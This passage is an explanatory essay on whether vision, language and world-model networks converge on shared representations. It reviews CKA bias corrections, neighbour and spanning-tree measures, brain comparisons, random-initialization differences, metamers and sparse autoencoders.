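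The effect of length is easiest to see with random numbers. Suppose that two networks give n pictures vectors of d unrelated random entries. Their CKA score ought to be zero, but it comes out at about

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 pictures and 1,024 entries per vector, the CKA score is about 0.5, and with 4,096 entries it is about 0.8. This happens because long random vectors have much larger dot products with themselves than with each other. Both networks' tables of dot products show this pattern, which raises the CKA score. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

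The number of layers matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances of a high score, while two with 10 layers each give 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer go with the right pictures. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After 200 shuffles they know what scores to expect without any real connection. If s is the original score and τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

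(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A pair of small networks with a score of 0.60 and a τ of 0.50 gets 0.20. A pair of large ones with 0.82 and 0.80 gets only 0.10, although its original score was higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the strength of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure that compares the overall shape of two sets of vectors, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed at about 0.85. The models also did not agree on the distances between close neighbours. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on how near they are.

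Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random numbers are a good guide to real networks, whose vectors are highly structured. They suggest that longer vectors help a network separate its attributes better, which would actually make networks more alike. This objection to the explanation is reasonable, but it is weaker against the correction, because Gröger and colleagues shuffled the networks' own vectors. Real likeness depends on matching each picture with its own caption, so the correction should leave most of it intact.

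### How local is a neighbourhood?

Koepke and colleagues accept the correction and use it in some of their own tests, but they object to calling the surviving agreement local. In a set of a million items, the nearest 1% is 10,000 items, which is too large a neighbourhood to call local. When they looked at much smaller neighbourhoods in large sets, the agreement between vision and language nearly disappeared.

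They are right that agreement on the closest items in a sparse set is weak evidence of convergence if it breaks down once closer items are available. But their result does not overturn the finding that the neighbour score on 1,024 pairs rises with model strength and that network size does not explain the rise.

The two groups also give different impressions of CKA. Koepke and colleagues find that the corrected score on the original 1,024 pictures rises from 0.66 to 0.82 as the new captions get longer. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. The results are compatible, because Gröger and colleagues were mainly asking whether the score grows with model strength, and models can be fairly similar without becoming more similar as they get stronger.

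### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and global measures. The neighbour score and CKA differ in more than scale, because the neighbour score depends only on *which* items are close, while CKA also depends on *how* close they are.

You and colleagues made a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, known as a minimum spanning tree. For 1,024 items, this takes 1,023 links. The measure is the share of links two models have in common. After correction, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

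This measure is less global than it sounds. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Unsurprisingly, then, the tree score and the neighbour score ranked the model pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The experiment also used the original 1,024 pairs, so it does not resolve the objection about larger sets.

The researchers then gave each shared neighbour or link only partial credit if the two models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are a and b after rescaling, the credit is

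exp(−|ln a − ln b| / τ)

Here τ is a setting that makes the test stricter as it gets smaller (it is unrelated to the τ in the shuffling correction).

| τ | Credit for a link that is 10% longer in one model | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter tests are bound to give lower scores, so the more informative result is that larger models lost much of their advantage over smaller ones, on both measures, as the test became stricter. The first two rows are roughly what one would see if the models typically disagreed about a shared link by 10% to 17%. A disagreement that small is weak evidence of shared distances, because long vectors tend to lie at similar distances from one another anyway. So You and colleagues have good evidence that networks increasingly agree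 on which items belong together, but little evidence that they are approaching a common set of distances.

### Networks that predict what happens next

A world model predicts what a scene will be like after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained several world models on five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze and moving a rope. The part that makes predictions had the same design in every model, but the models received their input from different vision networks, which stayed fixed during training.

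The prediction parts became more alike in most cases. For those that used the vision networks SigLIP and MAE, the neighbour score with a reference model built on DINOv2 rose over ten rounds of training. After the first round, the score was usually lower than the score between the vision networks themselves, so the prediction parts had not simply inherited their likeness from those networks. The score did not rise steadily with further training, up to about fifty rounds.

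The model that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different from the others. The network's design is a more likely explanation than the model's poor planning. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are all transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, while ResNet builds up its description from small neighbouring patches. The ResNet model was the weakest planner on most tasks, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than one of the DINOv2 models (72%) that closely resembled the reference.

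Li and colleagues also used stitching to join the first half of one prediction part to the second half of another. In the maze, a combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original model. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Combinations that began with the MAE model almost always failed at this task, although that model alone succeeded 56% of the time. Sharing a world and an objective therefore made these models more alike, but often not enough for one to use another's representations.

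### Language models and brains

Huh and colleagues expected convergence to extend to brains, since brains face the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Nearly all the studies gave a person and a model the same material, then tested how well a linear rule could predict the person's brain activity from the model's vectors.

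Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear rule more numbers to work with. When one group controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another group found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions.

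López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the evidence as supporting convergence between models and brains. It does support some shared structure, since one study found a connection between the two that remained after controlling for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. The evidence that the similarity keeps growing with scale is much weaker. A linear rule that predicts brain activity from a model's vectors can stretch those vectors, so accurate predictions do not show that the model and the brain place the same things at the same distances.

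In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many dimensions from vision networks with different designs and training tasks. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain activity measured with fMRI. Fewer than ten of them preserved most of a network's similarity to the brain. This resembles the finding that vision and language models agree best on their three strongest directions. However, fMRI averages the activity of very many neurons, so it may miss finer similarities and differences between brains and networks.

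### The same training from a different random start

The differences so far have had an obvious possible source, such as the input or the design. Johannes Mehrer and colleagues removed these sources in *Individual Differences among Deep Neural Network Models* (2020) by training copies of one network on the same small photographs and changing only the random numbers that training started from.

The copies classified pictures about equally well, but their representations differed substantially, especially in the later layers. The copies placed categories in similar positions relative to each other and differed mainly in how they arranged the pictures within a category. That would be expected if the task was to name the category, because that task doesn't determine which two cats should be closest. The networks were small by current standards. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which larger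 networks resembled each other more than smaller ones did, so the random start may matter less in large models.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied a different kind of individuality in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). Metamers are physically different things that a perceiver cannot tell apart, like the surfaces that match for people but not for pigeons. Feather's team started with a natural image or sound and generated another that caused nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. When they matched a late stage, people often could not recognise the result at all, even though the network responded to it as it did to the original.

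Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and the ones they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. So each network ignored some differences that its task did not require it to ignore. Training the networks to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did.

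Chance can also affect the tools researchers use to look inside networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such autoencoders from different random starts on the same language model and the same data. In one case, with a list of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared under both starts. The language model was the same each time, so this variation came from the autoencoders and is not evidence about whether two language models would differ.

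Bangachev and colleagues nevertheless found that features from sparse autoencoders were often more similar across modalities than the original vectors were. The two results are compatible. One list might have separate features for yellow things and citrus fruit, while another has a single feature for lemons. The lists would have few features in common, but both could still make one lemon the nearest neighbour of another.

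Bangachev and colleagues also tested their prediction that noise falls as data grows. As predicted, similarity across pairs of language models and related text models was higher for common words than for rare ones. A shortage of data would explain why two networks differ more on a rare word, even if chance determines the direction of each network's error.

### Which of the differences are arbitrary?

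| Type | Findings |
|---|---|
| Shared | Broad categories in pictures and text; some agreement on which items belong together; a few dimensions common to vision networks and brains |
| Explained by data, task or design | CLIP's greater similarity to language models; much closer agreement within a modality than between modalities; the ResNet world model's separate structure |
| Accidental | Arrangement of pictures within a category after different random starts; some of the changes that only one network ignores |

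The explanation test allows the differences in the second row. A model trained only on captions has a different history from one trained on pictures, so we shouldn't expect both to rate the same car as most similar. The table leaves out sparse autoencoder features because they vary with the autoencoder used, even when the network stays the same.

Differences that come only from random initialization fail the explanation test, but many of them affect the representation but not the percept. Two networks can arrange their representations of cats differently and still identify every cat. The difference affects the percept when a task depends on the arrangement. For example, the networks may disagree about which of two cats looks more like a third, and neither answer would reflect anything they had learned about cats.

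Metamers are a more serious problem because they fail the change test. If someone replaces a photograph of a dog with a pattern that looks like static, a network's percept should change, but it may remain "dog". The percept still passes the error test, since static is not a dog.

Such a mistake is easier to correct when other perceivers don't share it. A second network that responds differently to the static can reveal the first one's error. Comparing networks is much less useful when the error comes from shared experience. For example, a vote among the vision-language models that miscounted the legs of altered animals would nearly always have confirmed the mistake.
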